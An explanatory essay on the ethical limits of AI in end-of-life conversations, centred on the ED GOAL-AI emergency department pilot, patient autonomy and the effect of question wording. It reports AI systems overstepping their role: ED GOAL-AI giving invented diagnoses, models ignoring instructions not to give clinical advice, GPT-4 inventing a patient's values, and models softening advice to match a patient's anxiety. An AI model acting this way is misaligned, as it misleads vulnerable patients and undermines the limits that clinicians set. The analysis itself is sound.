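# Ethical limits on AI in end-of-life and serious illness conversations: patient autonomy, emotional safety and trust

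## What serious illness conversations are, and where AI enters them

A serious illness conversation is a structured talk in which a seriously ill person tells a doctor or nurse what they understand about their illness, what they value and fear, and what care they would accept. The clinician uses the answers to plan treatment and records them so that colleagues can use them too. The practice comes from palliative care, which focuses on comfort and quality of life in serious illness, but clinicians from other fields hold most of the conversations. Hospitals and researchers now use artificial intelligence to identify patients who should have the conversation, to transcribe it and, in a few experiments, to conduct part of it. Clinicians, ethicists and designers disagree about how far this should go, and most of the limits they propose are meant to protect patient autonomy, emotional safety or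 trust.

### A breathless patient and a missing record

*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case familiar to emergency doctors. An older person arrives frightened and struggling to breathe, and meets the doctor for the first time. Within minutes, the doctor has to choose between intubation and care that aims at comfort. Intubation, in which staff pass a tube into the windpipe so that a ventilator can do the breathing, may prolong the patient's life but leave them with a worse one. The doctor usually has enough clinical information to act, but no record of what the patient wants.

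For *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 emergency doctors and nurses. They describe almost the same case, but with a patient who has end-stage heart failure. They add that intubation can begin a long and invasive course of treatment in what may be the patient's final hours. Once the tube is in, the patient can no longer talk, so it is usually too late to ask what they want.

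Suppose this patient had sat down with a doctor six months earlier. The doctor would quite likely have followed the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, which Ariadne Labs, a health research centre in Boston, wrote for cancer clinics and which hospitals have since adapted for many other settings. In the version on Stanford Medicine's *Serious Illness Conversation Guide*, the talk goes like this:

1. The doctor asks permission to have the conversation at all.
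2. The doctor asks what the patient understands about their health, and how much they want to know about what lies ahead.
3. The doctor shares a prognosis in one of three forms: that the future is uncertain, that time may be short (always as a range, such as months to a year), or that everyday tasks may get harder. Then the doctor stops talking, allows silence and responds to whatever emotion comes.
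4. The doctor asks seven questions. They cover the patient's goals, worries, sources of strength, the activities they cannot imagine living without, how much they would go through for the possibility of more time, how much their family knows, and what they hope for.
5. The doctor repeats back what they heard, recommends a plan that fits it, and asks how the plan seems to the patient.

For the breathless patient, the most important question is how much they would go through. Someone who would accept two weeks on a ventilator for a fair chance of going home wants something quite different from someone who would refuse any treatment likely to end in a nursing home. Patients hear the prognosis before they answer, so their answers have some chance of fitting their situation.

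Clinicians change the guide's wording a good deal from place to place. Baxter, Pusa and colleagues (2023), in *Core elements of serious illness conversations*, reviewed 64 articles on the guide and its training programme in settings including kidney clinics, intensive care and children's medicine. They found that the same general questions and structure suited most settings.

### Planning ahead and deciding for someone else

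Advance care planning means working out and recording, while a person still can, what care they would want if they could no longer decide. *Advance Care Planning* (2022), an entry in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, describes it as valuable for everyone, whatever their age or health. The serious illness conversation is narrower: it is for people who are already ill, and some researchers reserve it for those who probably have less than a year to live. Planning usually produces an advance directive, a document in which a person gives instructions about care, appoints someone to decide for them, or does both. Instructions about single treatments can be ambiguous. "No ventilator" could mean never or just not permanently, and a doctor looking at a treatable pneumonia cannot tell which. For this reason, the standard form in the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions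 Act* (2023), a model law for US states to adopt, also has room for people to describe their goals and values.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision. Chaet (2019) separates it from competence, a legal standard that covers all of a person's decisions at all times. Clinicians judge capacity for one decision at one moment, and under the Uniform Act, too, someone may lack it for one choice and keep it for another. A breathless patient may be too short of oxygen to weigh weeks of intensive care against comfort, but still be able to say which of their children should speak for them. The AMA's *Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity* advises doctors to keep such patients in the discussion as far as they can take part.

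A surrogate makes decisions for a patient who has lost the capacity to make them. Patients can appoint a surrogate in advance, whom the Uniform Act calls an agent. Otherwise, the role usually passes to a relative or someone else close to the patient, and sometimes a court gives it to a guardian. The AMA asks doctors to treat the surrogate with the same respect as the patient. It also asks them to consult an ethics committee or similar body when a surrogate's choice is clearly not what the patient would have decided, or when it mainly serves the surrogate's own interests.

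Surrogates should decide by substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen, whatever they themselves would prefer. A son who cannot bear to lose his mother may have to refuse life-sustaining treatment because she would have refused it. The AMA's list of evidence he can use starts with her advance directive and medical record, and continues with her views about how life should be lived, how she told her own life story, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. He turns to her best interests only if this evidence gives no answer, and then weighs the pain a treatment would cause against the good it might do and the quality of life she would experience. A written record of a serious illness conversation supplies much of the evidence in her own words, which her family would otherwise have to reconstruct at the hospital.

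### How rarely and how late the conversations happen

Researchers often report that only 37% of seriously ill older adults have had such a conversation with a doctor, on average 33 days before death. The statistic appears in Rahman and colleagues' paper, in *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025), and in *Nurses’ Perceptions of Facilitating Advance Care Planning Conversations in the Emergency Department* (2021). It combines results from two American studies of people with advanced cancer, not all of whom were old.

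The 37% comes from a 2008 study. Its researchers recruited patients at seven outpatient sites between September 2002 and February 2008 and asked whether they had discussed with their doctor the care they would want if they were dying. Of the 332 patients who died during the study, 123 had said yes. Their average age was 58. They died a median of 4.4 months after joining, so some of those who said no may well have had that conversation later.

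The 33-day figure comes from a 2012 study of 2,155 people with stage IV lung or colorectal cancer, diagnosed between 2003 and 2005. The researchers combined interviews with medical records over 15 months. Among the 959 patients who died and whose records mentioned a discussion, the earliest one came a median of 33 days before death. More than half of the first recorded discussions took place in hospital. But the study also found some discussion for 73% of all patients, and for 87% of those who died, which is more than double the widely cited 37%. The researchers searched records as well as asking people, kept looking until death, and counted any talk about hospice or resuscitation, however brief. The percentage therefore depends a good deal on what counts as a conversation, since a note that a doctor mentioned hospice describes much less than the guide's five steps.

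The claim that serious illness conversations happen late has held up better than the claim that they are rare. In *End-of-life discussions reduce the utilization of life-sustaining treatments*, a study of 381,207 adults with cancer who died between 2012 and 2018, the median time from discussion to death was 34 days. Only 14.1% had a discussion, but the share rose from under 4% in the first three years to almost 25% in the last two.

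About three quarters of older Americans visit an emergency department in their last six months of life, and Ouchi and colleagues cite estimates that between 56% and 99% of older patients have no advance directive that staff there can use. *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions* examined 153 emergency patients at one hospital who died or went to hospice care within 48 hours, or entered intensive care. Ten of them had a do-not-resuscitate order when they arrived. After the hospital gave staff workshops, reminders and feedback, the share of patients who had a conversation about their goals of care in the department rose only from 38% to 40%.

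Lack of time explains part of this. The guide often takes more than 20 minutes, while an emergency clinician spends about 16 minutes in direct contact with a patient. Many doctors also fear that the conversation will do harm. In the 2008 study, however, patients who had these conversations were no more likely to be depressed than those who had not, and 1.6% of them spent time on a ventilator in their last week, compared with 11.0% of the others. The study adjusted for differences between the two groups, but patients who choose to talk about dying may differ in unmeasured ways.

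A randomised trial by Ouchi and colleagues avoids that problem. Nurses spoke by video for about 15 minutes with 70 seriously ill patients during or after an emergency visit, while 71 others received usual care. Six months later, the patients' own clinicians had recorded the wishes of 22 people in the nurses' group and 9 in the other. The trial's main measure, patients' stated readiness to talk to their doctor, did not differ between the groups. A short conversation with a stranger can evidently lead to more patients having their wishes recorded, but each conversation needs a trained nurse. AI developers hope their tools can meet that need.

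### Four roles for AI

Some uses of AI bring it closer to the patient than others. The most distant use is identifying people who should have a serious illness conversation. Doctors do this poorly, mostly because they overestimate how long their patients will live. In a trial described by Zhao and colleagues, Manz and colleagues (2020) sent cancer clinicians reminders and computer estimates of which patients were likely to die soon, and the clinicians held more of these conversations.

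Clinician-facing AI supports the clinician, who still does the talking. It might gather scattered notes before the meeting, suggest a question during it or draft the record afterwards. Two of the 11 clinicians whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed already used software to transcribe their conversations. Other interviewees also wanted this kind of help, but worried about losing the human connection and the freedom to use their own judgment.

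Patient-facing AI talks or writes to the patient directly. In *Enhancing serious illness communication using artificial intelligence* (2022), Chua, Ritchie and Bates found no studies of chatbots with seriously ill patients and suggested using them only to collect information before a visit. Rahman and colleagues have since tried ED GOAL-AI, a voice program that runs on a language model (an AI system trained on text that produces replies in ordinary language), with 55 older emergency patients. They gave it five questions to ask about values and left prognosis and recommendations to the clinicians.

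The last role is to represent patients who lack the capacity to make their own decisions. Ethicists have proposed preference predictors, systems that would estimate what treatment such a patient would have chosen, to help surrogates or even replace them.

In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a short guide for clinicians, Luonuansuu, Christensen and Hutchinson (2024) divide tasks more simply, into those with and without direct patient contact. They argue that direct contact generally carries more ethical risk, and they rank responding to emotion, breaking news of a poor prognosis and recommending treatment as the riskiest tasks. This division works well for the first three roles but badly for the fourth. A preference predictor may never communicate with the patient, who may be unconscious, but it could affect whether the patient lives. Recording can also affect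 care more directly than it seems to, because if the breathless patient can no longer speak, a summary that software wrote months earlier may be all the doctor has.

### Why autonomy, emotional safety and trust

Rahman and colleagues argue that a chatbot's mistakes matter more in serious illness conversations than elsewhere because they put patient autonomy, emotional safety and trust at risk. The conversation is meant to bring out the patient's own wishes, so it depends on patient autonomy, which is a patient's authority over their own care, exercised with understanding and without controlling influence. Pinto, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Palliative Care Communication*, accordingly insist that AI must not interfere with autonomy or informed consent. The conversation also makes frightened people think about dying, so it requires emotional safety,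 which means protection from avoidable emotional harm and freedom to speak, stay silent or stop. In *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, a British study, some of the patients interviewed still felt fear and worry afterwards, even though they had found the conversation worthwhile. And people tell the truth about such things only to someone they trust, meaning someone they take to be answerable to them and on their side. Clinicians already hold themselves to much the same standards without AI. For *Redesigning a Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2026), researchers asked clinicians, patients and caregivers how to improve the guide. The participants wanted an opening that builds trust and gives the patient "a voice and choice", and all nine of the patients and caregivers who answered the final survey rejected the idea that the new version was more upsetting than worthwhile. Critics of medical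 AI also raise privacy, bias and data ownership, but those worries apply just as much to software that reads X-rays.

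## What counts as crossing a limit: a trial in an emergency department

Rahman and colleagues allowed ED GOAL-AI, their voice program for older patients in the emergency department, to ask people what they valued, but never to offer a diagnosis, a prognosis or advice on treatment. In one of the 55 conversations it made diagnostic statements anyway, and the researchers ended the session. They argue that a failure like this is worse than an ordinary software error because the program broke the limits of its role.

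### How the program worked

The team ran everything on local hardware because what people say about dying is sensitive health information. One program detected when the patient was speaking, and another turned the speech into text. A language model wrote a reply based on the conversation so far, and a fourth program read it aloud. The screen showed no face. For older listeners, the team slowed the voice by 10% and made the program wait longer during pauses.

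The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model that anyone can download. They fine-tuned it (trained it further for one task) on 500 artificial conversations. These were generated from transcripts of real conversations and checked by clinical researchers. They covered the order of the questions, how to acknowledge an answer, and how to offer a short supportive sentence to someone in distress before moving on.

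The program asked patients about five things:

1. what a good day looks like for them
2. what they understand about their medical problems
3. what matters most to them about their future medical care
4. whether they have told the people closest to them what care they would accept if they got sicker
5. what would be most important to them if time became short

It acknowledged each answer and could ask up to two follow-up questions if the answer was brief or unclear. Its written instructions were to act as a compassionate facilitator, make no medical statements, and refer medical questions to the clinicians.

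The ban affected what the program could find out. The Ariadne Labs guide puts the prognosis first, but here patients had to imagine time becoming short without anyone telling them whether that was likely. The researchers also left out the question of how much patients would go through for more time, which matters most for the breathless patient. And the second question invited patients to talk about their diagnoses, which the program was not allowed to discuss.

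### What patients thought of it

Research staff asked the treating clinician's permission before approaching a patient. Patients who agreed had one conversation of about five minutes on a tablet. Staff stayed with them to fix technical problems and step in if necessary, but did not steer the discussion. If a patient became distressed or the program failed badly, the patient could stop, and a doctor trained in these conversations would look after them.

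Forty-nine of the 55 patients finished the conversation, in 4.5 minutes on average. Of the other six conversations, one ended because the audio failed, two because the program got stuck repeating a question, and one because of the invented diagnosis. Of the remaining two patients, one asked to stop and medical staff interrupted the other.

Patients then rated the program on four five-point scales. Fifty-two called it "completely respectful", but only 36 gave it the top rating for ease of conversation, perhaps because the subject is hard to discuss. Just 49 people finished, so at least three of the 52 top ratings for respect came from people whose conversation had broken off. Those three made up at least half of the interrupted patients, so the respect scale is a poor way to detect failures.

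The paper has two figures for acceptability. A caption gives 46 of 55, or 84%, and the text gives over 90%, which would take at least 50 people. Most likely, 46 patients chose "completely acceptable" and a few more chose "somewhat acceptable", since the text counts both answers as positive. The 46 could instead be a share of the 49 who finished, which would make 94%, but the paper's other percentages are based on all 55. Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* gives 46 as the number of patients who found the conversations appropriate and were comfortable taking part, which is probably a slight undercount. Either figure compares well with the 83% that *Nurses’ Perceptions of Facilitating Advance Care Planning Conversations in the Emergency Department* reports for an earlier, doctor-led version of ED GOAL, piloted with 50 seriously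 ill older adults.

Patients also rated how well they felt their doctors and the program heard and understood what mattered to them in their care. Doctors averaged 4.49 out of 5 and ED GOAL-AI 4.25. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .129). If patients felt equally heard by both, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Rahman and colleagues call the ratings "comparable".

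That is more than the test can show. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result means only that researchers have failed to find evidence of a difference. To show that two things are practically equal, they have to decide how large a gap would matter and then show that the real gap is smaller. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* describes how to design a trial for this purpose when researchers expect a simpler treatment to work about as well as the standard one. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the ED GOAL-AI data fit anything from doctors scoring 0.55 points higher to the program scoring 0.07 points higher. On a different five-point scale, which measures readiness to plan ahead, Ouchi and colleagues count 0.4 as a moderate effect. So the program could be worse than doctors by an amount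 that patients would notice.

Doctors may also be the wrong comparison, because the human alternative to ED GOAL-AI is a nurse who has 15 minutes free. In Ouchi and colleagues' trial, 53 of 70 patients (76%) felt completely heard by the nurse or other study clinician who held the conversation, and 30 (43%) by their own doctor. In the study of ED GOAL-AI, the program scored slightly below doctors. The two studies had different patients and worded the question differently, so this is only a hint that nurses do better than the program.

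This was a single-arm trial with no comparison group who talked to a nurse or had usual care, so we can't tell what ED GOAL-AI added. The ratings also come only from English speakers who had agreed to discuss the end of life with a computer, and 89% of them were white. Most of them may not have been seriously ill. Twenty qualified because of metastatic cancer, heart failure, lung disease or kidney disease, but the other 35 qualified because they were 70 or older. A healthy 72-year-old with a broken wrist could have taken part, and for that person the five questions are closer to ordinary advance care planning. Ouchi and colleagues, by contrast, enrolled only people who had a serious illness or whose doctor would not have been surprised if they died within a year.

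The program's worst emotional lapses came in several early conversations, when seriously ill patients began to cry and it replied with phrases like "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to avoid such phrases because they claim an experience the clinician has not had. If "seriously ill" refers to the 20 patients who qualified through illness, several conversations is a large share. These replies did not lower the completion rate, because a patient can cry, get a poor reply and still reach the last question.

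### What 32 clean conversations can show

All four technical failures occurred in the first 23 conversations. The researchers traced them to a fault in the model's key-value cache, which stores the earlier part of a conversation while the model writes its next reply. After they fixed it, they saw no technical failures in the remaining 32 or so conversations.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a simple way to work out what a clean run like this can rule out. Suppose that the program fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, each independent of the others. The chance of 32 in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^32. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is:

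*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.089

The 32 conversations therefore rule out only failure rates above about 9%, with 95% confidence. A program that failed one patient in 12 could still have gone through all 32 without a failure. The rule of three, a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of patients, gives almost the same limit, 9.4%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nothing went wrong in a small pilot.

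The repair almost certainly reduced technical failures overall. Four of the 23 conversations before it failed, and at that rate the chance of 32 clean ones would be about 0.2%. The evidence that it prevented another invented diagnosis is much weaker, because that happened only once in the 23 conversations. Even if the repair had done nothing to prevent it, there would be about a 24% chance of not seeing it again in the next 32. Smit Desai, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that it was "a very strange case of hallucination", that the response was "not very nice", and that the team had solved the problem. They may well have, but the later conversations are too few to confirm it, so that confidence has to rest on the team's analysis of the software fault.

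Larger tests are feasible. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, researchers would need 299 conversations without a failure, and to rule out a rate above 0.1% they would need about 3,000. Viranda (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, recorded 473 sessions between 80 older adults and a voice agent in three days. But those people were at home talking about their lives and habits, and such conversations are much easier to arrange than ones about dying in an emergency department. Repeated sessions with the same person also count for less than sessions with different people, because Carter and Woolson's formula assumes independent patients.

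It also matters how thoroughly anyone looked for harms, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask when a report lists none. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's medical history by text chat, with 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat live and had four reasons to stop it: a risk that someone would come to harm, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient to end the session. No doctor had to stop a chat, which rules out a stopping rate above about 3%. But halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model with a faster one, so the bound for the final version is nearer 6%.

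### Errors, breaches of role and breaches of rights

Rahman and colleagues write that conversational failures in serious illness are "best understood as boundary violations rather than general performance errors", partly because a fluent program can seem to have an authority or understanding that it lacks. They add that even a rare violation has outsized ethical and emotional consequences in acute care. The study offers little support for this claim, since it had one violation and did not measure how it affected the patient.

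Clinicians usually reserve "boundary violation" for more serious acts. Ho, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Physician-patient boundaries in palliative care*, follow a common distinction between boundary violations, such as sexual misconduct or financial exploitation, and boundary crossings, which are departures from usual practice that may be harmless or even helpful. A doctor who prays with a dying patient at the patient's request might be crossing a boundary. By this standard, a tablet that gives a diagnosis outside its role has probably crossed a boundary rather than violated one, since nobody exploited the patient. Crossings can do harm even when they are unintended, and *Being a ‘good’ doctor* notes that they may make later violations more likely. Rahman and colleagues use "violation" more broadly, for any act outside the role they gave the program.

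Medicine also has a long-standing way of sorting errors. The sociologist Charles Bosk, who studied surgeons in the 1970s, separated mistakes of technique and judgement from breaches of the profession's norms. *How psychotherapists handle treatment errors* (Medau, Jox and Reiter-Theil, 2013) applies similar categories to psychotherapy and gives breach of confidentiality as an example of a normative error. Bosk also distinguished normal mistakes, which colleagues may forgive, from those that come from "negligence, ignorance, or ineptitude", a phrase quoted in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*.

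Blame of that kind makes little sense for software, but it does for the people who build it. Clinicians learn the limits of their role largely from one another. According to *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, workplace norms shape conduct far more than written codes do. A language model has only its training and its instructions, and it does not always follow its instructions. When Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to stay within the US regulator's rules on clinical advice, both readily gave the kind of advice that only an authorised medical device should give (*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*). Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned their model partly because they knew that prompting alone was not enough. A developer who relies only on a written ban can hardly claim that a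 breach was unforeseeable.

Three kinds of failure need separating here, and the useful question about each is who could have made the act acceptable.

An inaccuracy is a false statement that a system makes while doing its proper job. During one chat, AMIE described a patient's past surgery as if it were still to come, and the supervising doctor corrected it. Taking a surgical history was part of AMIE's task, so the mistake was an inaccuracy that further permission would not have fixed.

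A system breaches its role when it does something it should not do in that role, even if it does it well. ED GOAL-AI's diagnostic statements would have been a breach even if they had been true, because a patient who learns of a new illness needs someone who can answer questions, examine them and stay with them. AMIE, however, was supposed to suggest diagnoses. Its lists included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients, it presented the diagnoses as possibilities to discuss, and each patient had an appointment within five days. A hospital can therefore make such an act legitimate by changing the system's role, as long as it also provides the safeguards that the new role needs.

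A breach of a patient's rights is different because the hospital cannot authorise it. Suppose that ED GOAL-AI sent a woman's answers about dying to her daughter without asking her. Even if the answers were accurate and passing on summaries were part of the program's job, only the patient could permit it. It would also have been a breach if the program had kept going after one of the 55 patients asked to stop. People who work with these programs can commit this kind of breach too. Medau and colleagues report that medical ethicists regard a patient's right to the truth as even stronger when a professional has harmed them. A researcher who ended the conversation about the invented diagnosis without telling the patient that it was baseless would therefore have wronged the patient. In the AMIE study, supervisors spoke to each patient immediately after the chat and corrected any errors they had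 noticed.

A single event can be all three. An invented diagnosis is false, falls outside the program's role, and also overrides the patient's choice if they had made clear that they did not want medical news. But most of ED GOAL-AI's failures were none of these. The lost audio and repeated questions were malfunctions. When the program replied to tearful patients, it was responding to emotion as its designers had asked, but it did so badly. Rahman and colleagues' description therefore fits only one of their four technical failures, and calling them all boundary violations would hide that they need different remedies.

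### Whether a rare breach should weigh more

In this trial the breach was not much rarer than the small faults. The program invented one diagnosis and got stuck in two repeated-question loops. At a rate of one in 55, a hospital that used the program with 1,000 patients a year would see about 18 invented diagnoses, though the repair should have reduced that number.

Suppose, though, that later versions invent a diagnosis in one of every thousand conversations and irritatingly repeat a question in one of every ten. There are good reasons to worry more about the invented diagnosis. A patient who hears the same question twice knows that something has gone wrong, but may have no way of telling that a diagnosis is invented. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that patients cannot always tell good medical advice from bad. The error can also affect later care. A man who wrongly believes that his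 cancer has returned may say that he wants no more hospital treatment, and a doctor could read that answer months later, when the man can no longer speak.

Faults that seem small deserve attention because some of them are serious. If a patient begins to cry, gets a stock phrase in reply and decides to say no more, the record will lack whatever they were about to say, and nobody will notice. Repeated across hundreds of patients, this fault could do more damage in total than one invented diagnosis that a nurse corrects within a minute.

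A rule that any breach disqualifies the system would also be stricter than the one we apply to clinicians. In *The Ethics of Error in Medicine* (2020), the emergency doctors Grossman, Gurley and Wolfe accept that error is a consequence of practising medicine ethically, and ask health systems to organise themselves to reduce it. One important difference from clinicians is that every copy of the software shares the same fault until someone repairs it, although the repair can then reach every copy.

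The seriousness of a failure should therefore depend mainly on whether the patient or a member of staff can notice and correct it in time. By this standard, a breach of role is usually more serious than a malfunction, even when it is much rarer. Breaches of rights are harder to trade off against benefits, because the time the program saved other patients does not justify what happened to the woman whose answers went to her daughter.

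Any such weighing also requires evidence of benefit. Ouchi and colleagues could at least show that more patients had their wishes entered in the medical record after a conversation with a nurse. Rahman and colleagues did not measure whether anything their patients said reached a doctor or changed their treatment. They also had staff with every patient, and those staff were able to end the conversation when the program produced its diagnosis. A hospital that used ED GOAL-AI to save staff time would be tempted to remove them, and the trial provides no evidence about what would happen without them.

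## Patient autonomy: whose wishes come out of the conversation

Even if a later version of ED GOAL-AI invented no diagnoses, never got stuck, and gave the doctor an accurate summary of what each patient said, a worry about patient autonomy would remain. Some patients work out what they want only while they are talking, so the program's questions may help produce the wishes it records. How much that matters depends on what autonomy requires.

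### Deciding alone and deciding among others

Most bioethicists start from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It holds that people choose autonomously when they act intentionally, understand what they are doing, and are free of controlling influences. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of Faden and Beauchamp's 1986 book on informed consent, applies these conditions to patients. It requires only substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control. This is realistic because few patients understand a treatment completely.

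Faden and Beauchamp add a fourth condition, that the patient must authorise the professional to act. This means giving permission on one's own authority and accepting some responsibility for what follows. A patient who just goes along with the doctor has assented without authorising anything, and they compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. An informed refusal requires the same intention, understanding and freedom, but the patient withholds permission.

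Hospitals mostly check whether a consent satisfies the rules, which is different from whether the patient authorised the treatment autonomously. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, a 19-year-old thinks hard and decides to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where nobody under 21 can consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect. The opposite case, in which a patient signs a valid form with no idea what he has agreed to, is probably more common.

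A rival account, which Stoljar calls relational in *Autonomy*, starts from the fact that people learn to make choices, and go on making them, among other people. Relationships and social pressures can strengthen or damage a person's ability to decide, even when nobody is forcing them. The person who decides is still an individual, so relational autonomy does not mean deciding jointly with one's family.

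The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie illustrates this with two patients facing decisions about life-preserving treatment. Ms B. was paralysed from the neck down and asked doctors to switch off her ventilator. She knew her options and thought her life could no longer be worthwhile in the way she wanted. Mrs H. had lost part of a leg to an aggressive bone cancer, and her husband had left her because of her disability. According to Mackenzie, she could not see her life as worth living without him. Mrs H. might well meet Beauchamp and Childress's conditions, since she could understand her situation and act intentionally with nobody controlling her. Mackenzie still doubts her autonomy, because Mrs H. lacked the sense of her own worth that she needed to imagine a different future.

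The danger of the relational account is that a doctor could dismiss any refusal he dislikes as a symptom of low self-worth. It is safer to treat a case like Mrs H.'s as a reason to keep talking than as a reason to overrule her. Even so, the relational account sets a higher standard for a patient-facing AI than the textbook account does, because a program could avoid deceiving or pressuring Mrs H. and still leave her as alone with her despair as before.

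### Four ways to help someone choose

Doctors have argued for decades about how far they should go in helping patients work out what they want. Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) sets out four positions, each with its own idea of autonomy.

| Model | The patient's values | What the doctor does | What autonomy amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Decides what is best and encourages the patient to accept it | Agreeing, at the time or later |
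| Informative | Fixed and known to the patient | Supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice | Control over medical decisions |
| Interpretive | Unclear and sometimes in conflict | Helps the patient to work them out and finds a treatment to fit | Understanding oneself |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argues for the health-related values that seem most worthwhile, without coercion | Moral self-development |

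One of their examples is a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who had firmly decided against more chemotherapy if the disease came back. It comes back a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she is torn. An informative doctor could only repeat the odds. An interpretive doctor would help her see how much the birth matters to her compared with the burdens of treatment. A deliberative doctor might go further and say which choice seemed better.

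Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, though they accept that other models suit some situations. They object to the informative model because people often do not know what they want, and can reflect on their wishes and change them. They concede that the interpretive and deliberative models can become paternalistic. A doctor with little time may impose his own values while believing that he is describing the patient's, and an overwhelmed patient may accept the description.

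The Serious Illness Conversation Guide is closest to the interpretive model, since the doctor asks what matters, repeats it back and recommends a plan to fit. ED GOAL-AI only asked what matters. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) show in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* that a language model could do much more. They gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, a case from Emanuel and Emanuel's paper and told it to write a dialogue in the style of each of that paper's models. The patient was a recently divorced 43-year-old legal aide with breast cancer that had not spread. Zohny and colleagues suggest that patients could choose the style they prefer, a choice few clinicians have the time or skill to offer, and see this as a gain in autonomy.

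In their dialogues, GPT-4's paternalistic doctor pressed the woman to have a mastectomy, while its deliberative doctor ended by booking an operation to remove only the tumour, followed by radiation. In Emanuel and Emanuel's original, even the paternalistic doctor recommended the smaller operation, because patients live just as long and keep the breast. A patient who chose a style of conversation might therefore get a different operation too. In the interpretive dialogue, GPT-4 also gave the woman children, whom the original case never mentions, and had her call them her priority, so it had invented the values its doctor drew out. Since GPT-4 wrote both sides and no patient took part, the dialogues show that a model can imitate the four styles, but not that it can find out what a real person values.

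### How questions about values could steer the answers

The argument for limiting AI on grounds of autonomy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many patients work out what they value during the conversation, and do not simply report wishes they already had.
2. An AI's wording, the order in which it presents things and its agreeableness affect what they work out.
3. Patients cannot see this influence.
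4. Therefore an AI that asks patients about their values may steer them, and a doctor will read the result as the patient's own wish.

Clinicians who hold these conversations would recognise the claim that values form along the way. Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied advance care planning consultations at a hospital in Taiwan for *PreCare*, and staff told them that most patients had never thought about their own end of life. A social worker remembered someone who said nothing throughout the consultation and then chose to receive every treatment. The shocked family kept asking questions afterwards, until it emerged that the person wanted to die with dignity and needed to sign a new document. The social worker thought this had revealed the person's real wish, though the relatives may instead have persuaded the person to change their mind. Many other patients, like Ms B., already know exactly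 what they want, and questions are much less likely to steer them.

The best evidence on wording comes from studying doctors, not AI. Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, asked 167 adults in Japan to imagine that their elderly mother was in a coma and unlikely to improve, and that a doctor asked whether they would want resuscitation if her heart stopped. Among those who read a sentence saying that resuscitation might prolong her life slightly, 53% declined it. Among those who instead read that it might make her suffer more, 79% declined.

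In a second experiment with 332 people, everyone read both sentences and only the order changed. When the chance of longer life came last, 73% declined, compared with 76% when the suffering came last. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a gap of up to about 13 points, so order may still matter a little. Most of the influence disappeared when people read both the harm and the benefit, which suggests that presenting both could be a remedy.

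Inarimori and Maeda also report that more people declined resuscitation when the doctor presented declining it as "natural" care at the end of life. That result is harder to interpret because both groups read that the mother could be cared for in a natural way, but one also read about suffering and the other about a longer life. The difference may have come from those sentences rather than the word "natural".

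The evidence on agreeableness is indirect. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the records of 67 people with unruptured brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. When the case described the patient in the third person, all three models always made a definite recommendation. When the same facts came in the patient's own voice, all three sometimes hedged, and they recommended open surgery much less often. When the patient expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude made no definite recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases. Some of this may be appropriate caution with a worried person, but if a model's advice changes with the patient's mood, a frightened patient may mistake a reflection of their own fear for an independent opinion.

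Patients could hardly notice any of this, since each person in the Japanese experiments saw only one version of the doctor's speech and had no way of knowing that a sentence was missing. A model can also persuade people without bad intentions. Zohny and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 changed people's minds in debates more often than human opponents did. They add that nobody yet knows at what point a model told to persuade in the deliberative style would start to manipulate, for example by leaving out studies that favour another treatment.

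The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that an AI *may* steer patients. The wording experiments used online volunteers who imagined talking with a doctor and decided for someone else, and the aneurysm study measured the advice models gave, not the choices patients made. A direct test would randomly assign seriously ill people to differently worded versions of the same program and compare what they said they wanted.

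A program can also influence a patient without controlling her. Faden and Beauchamp write that it makes no difference where a proposal comes from, as long as the patient authorises it autonomously. Few people would call it a violation if a program added to her understanding by telling her how often resuscitation fails, but a program that mentions only the suffering influences her by leaving something out. One practical check is to tell her what the question left out and see whether she stands by her answer. The guide's last step, in which the doctor repeats back what they heard, allows for this. It works better if a person does the repeating, because a program would probably repeat its own slant along with the patient's answer.

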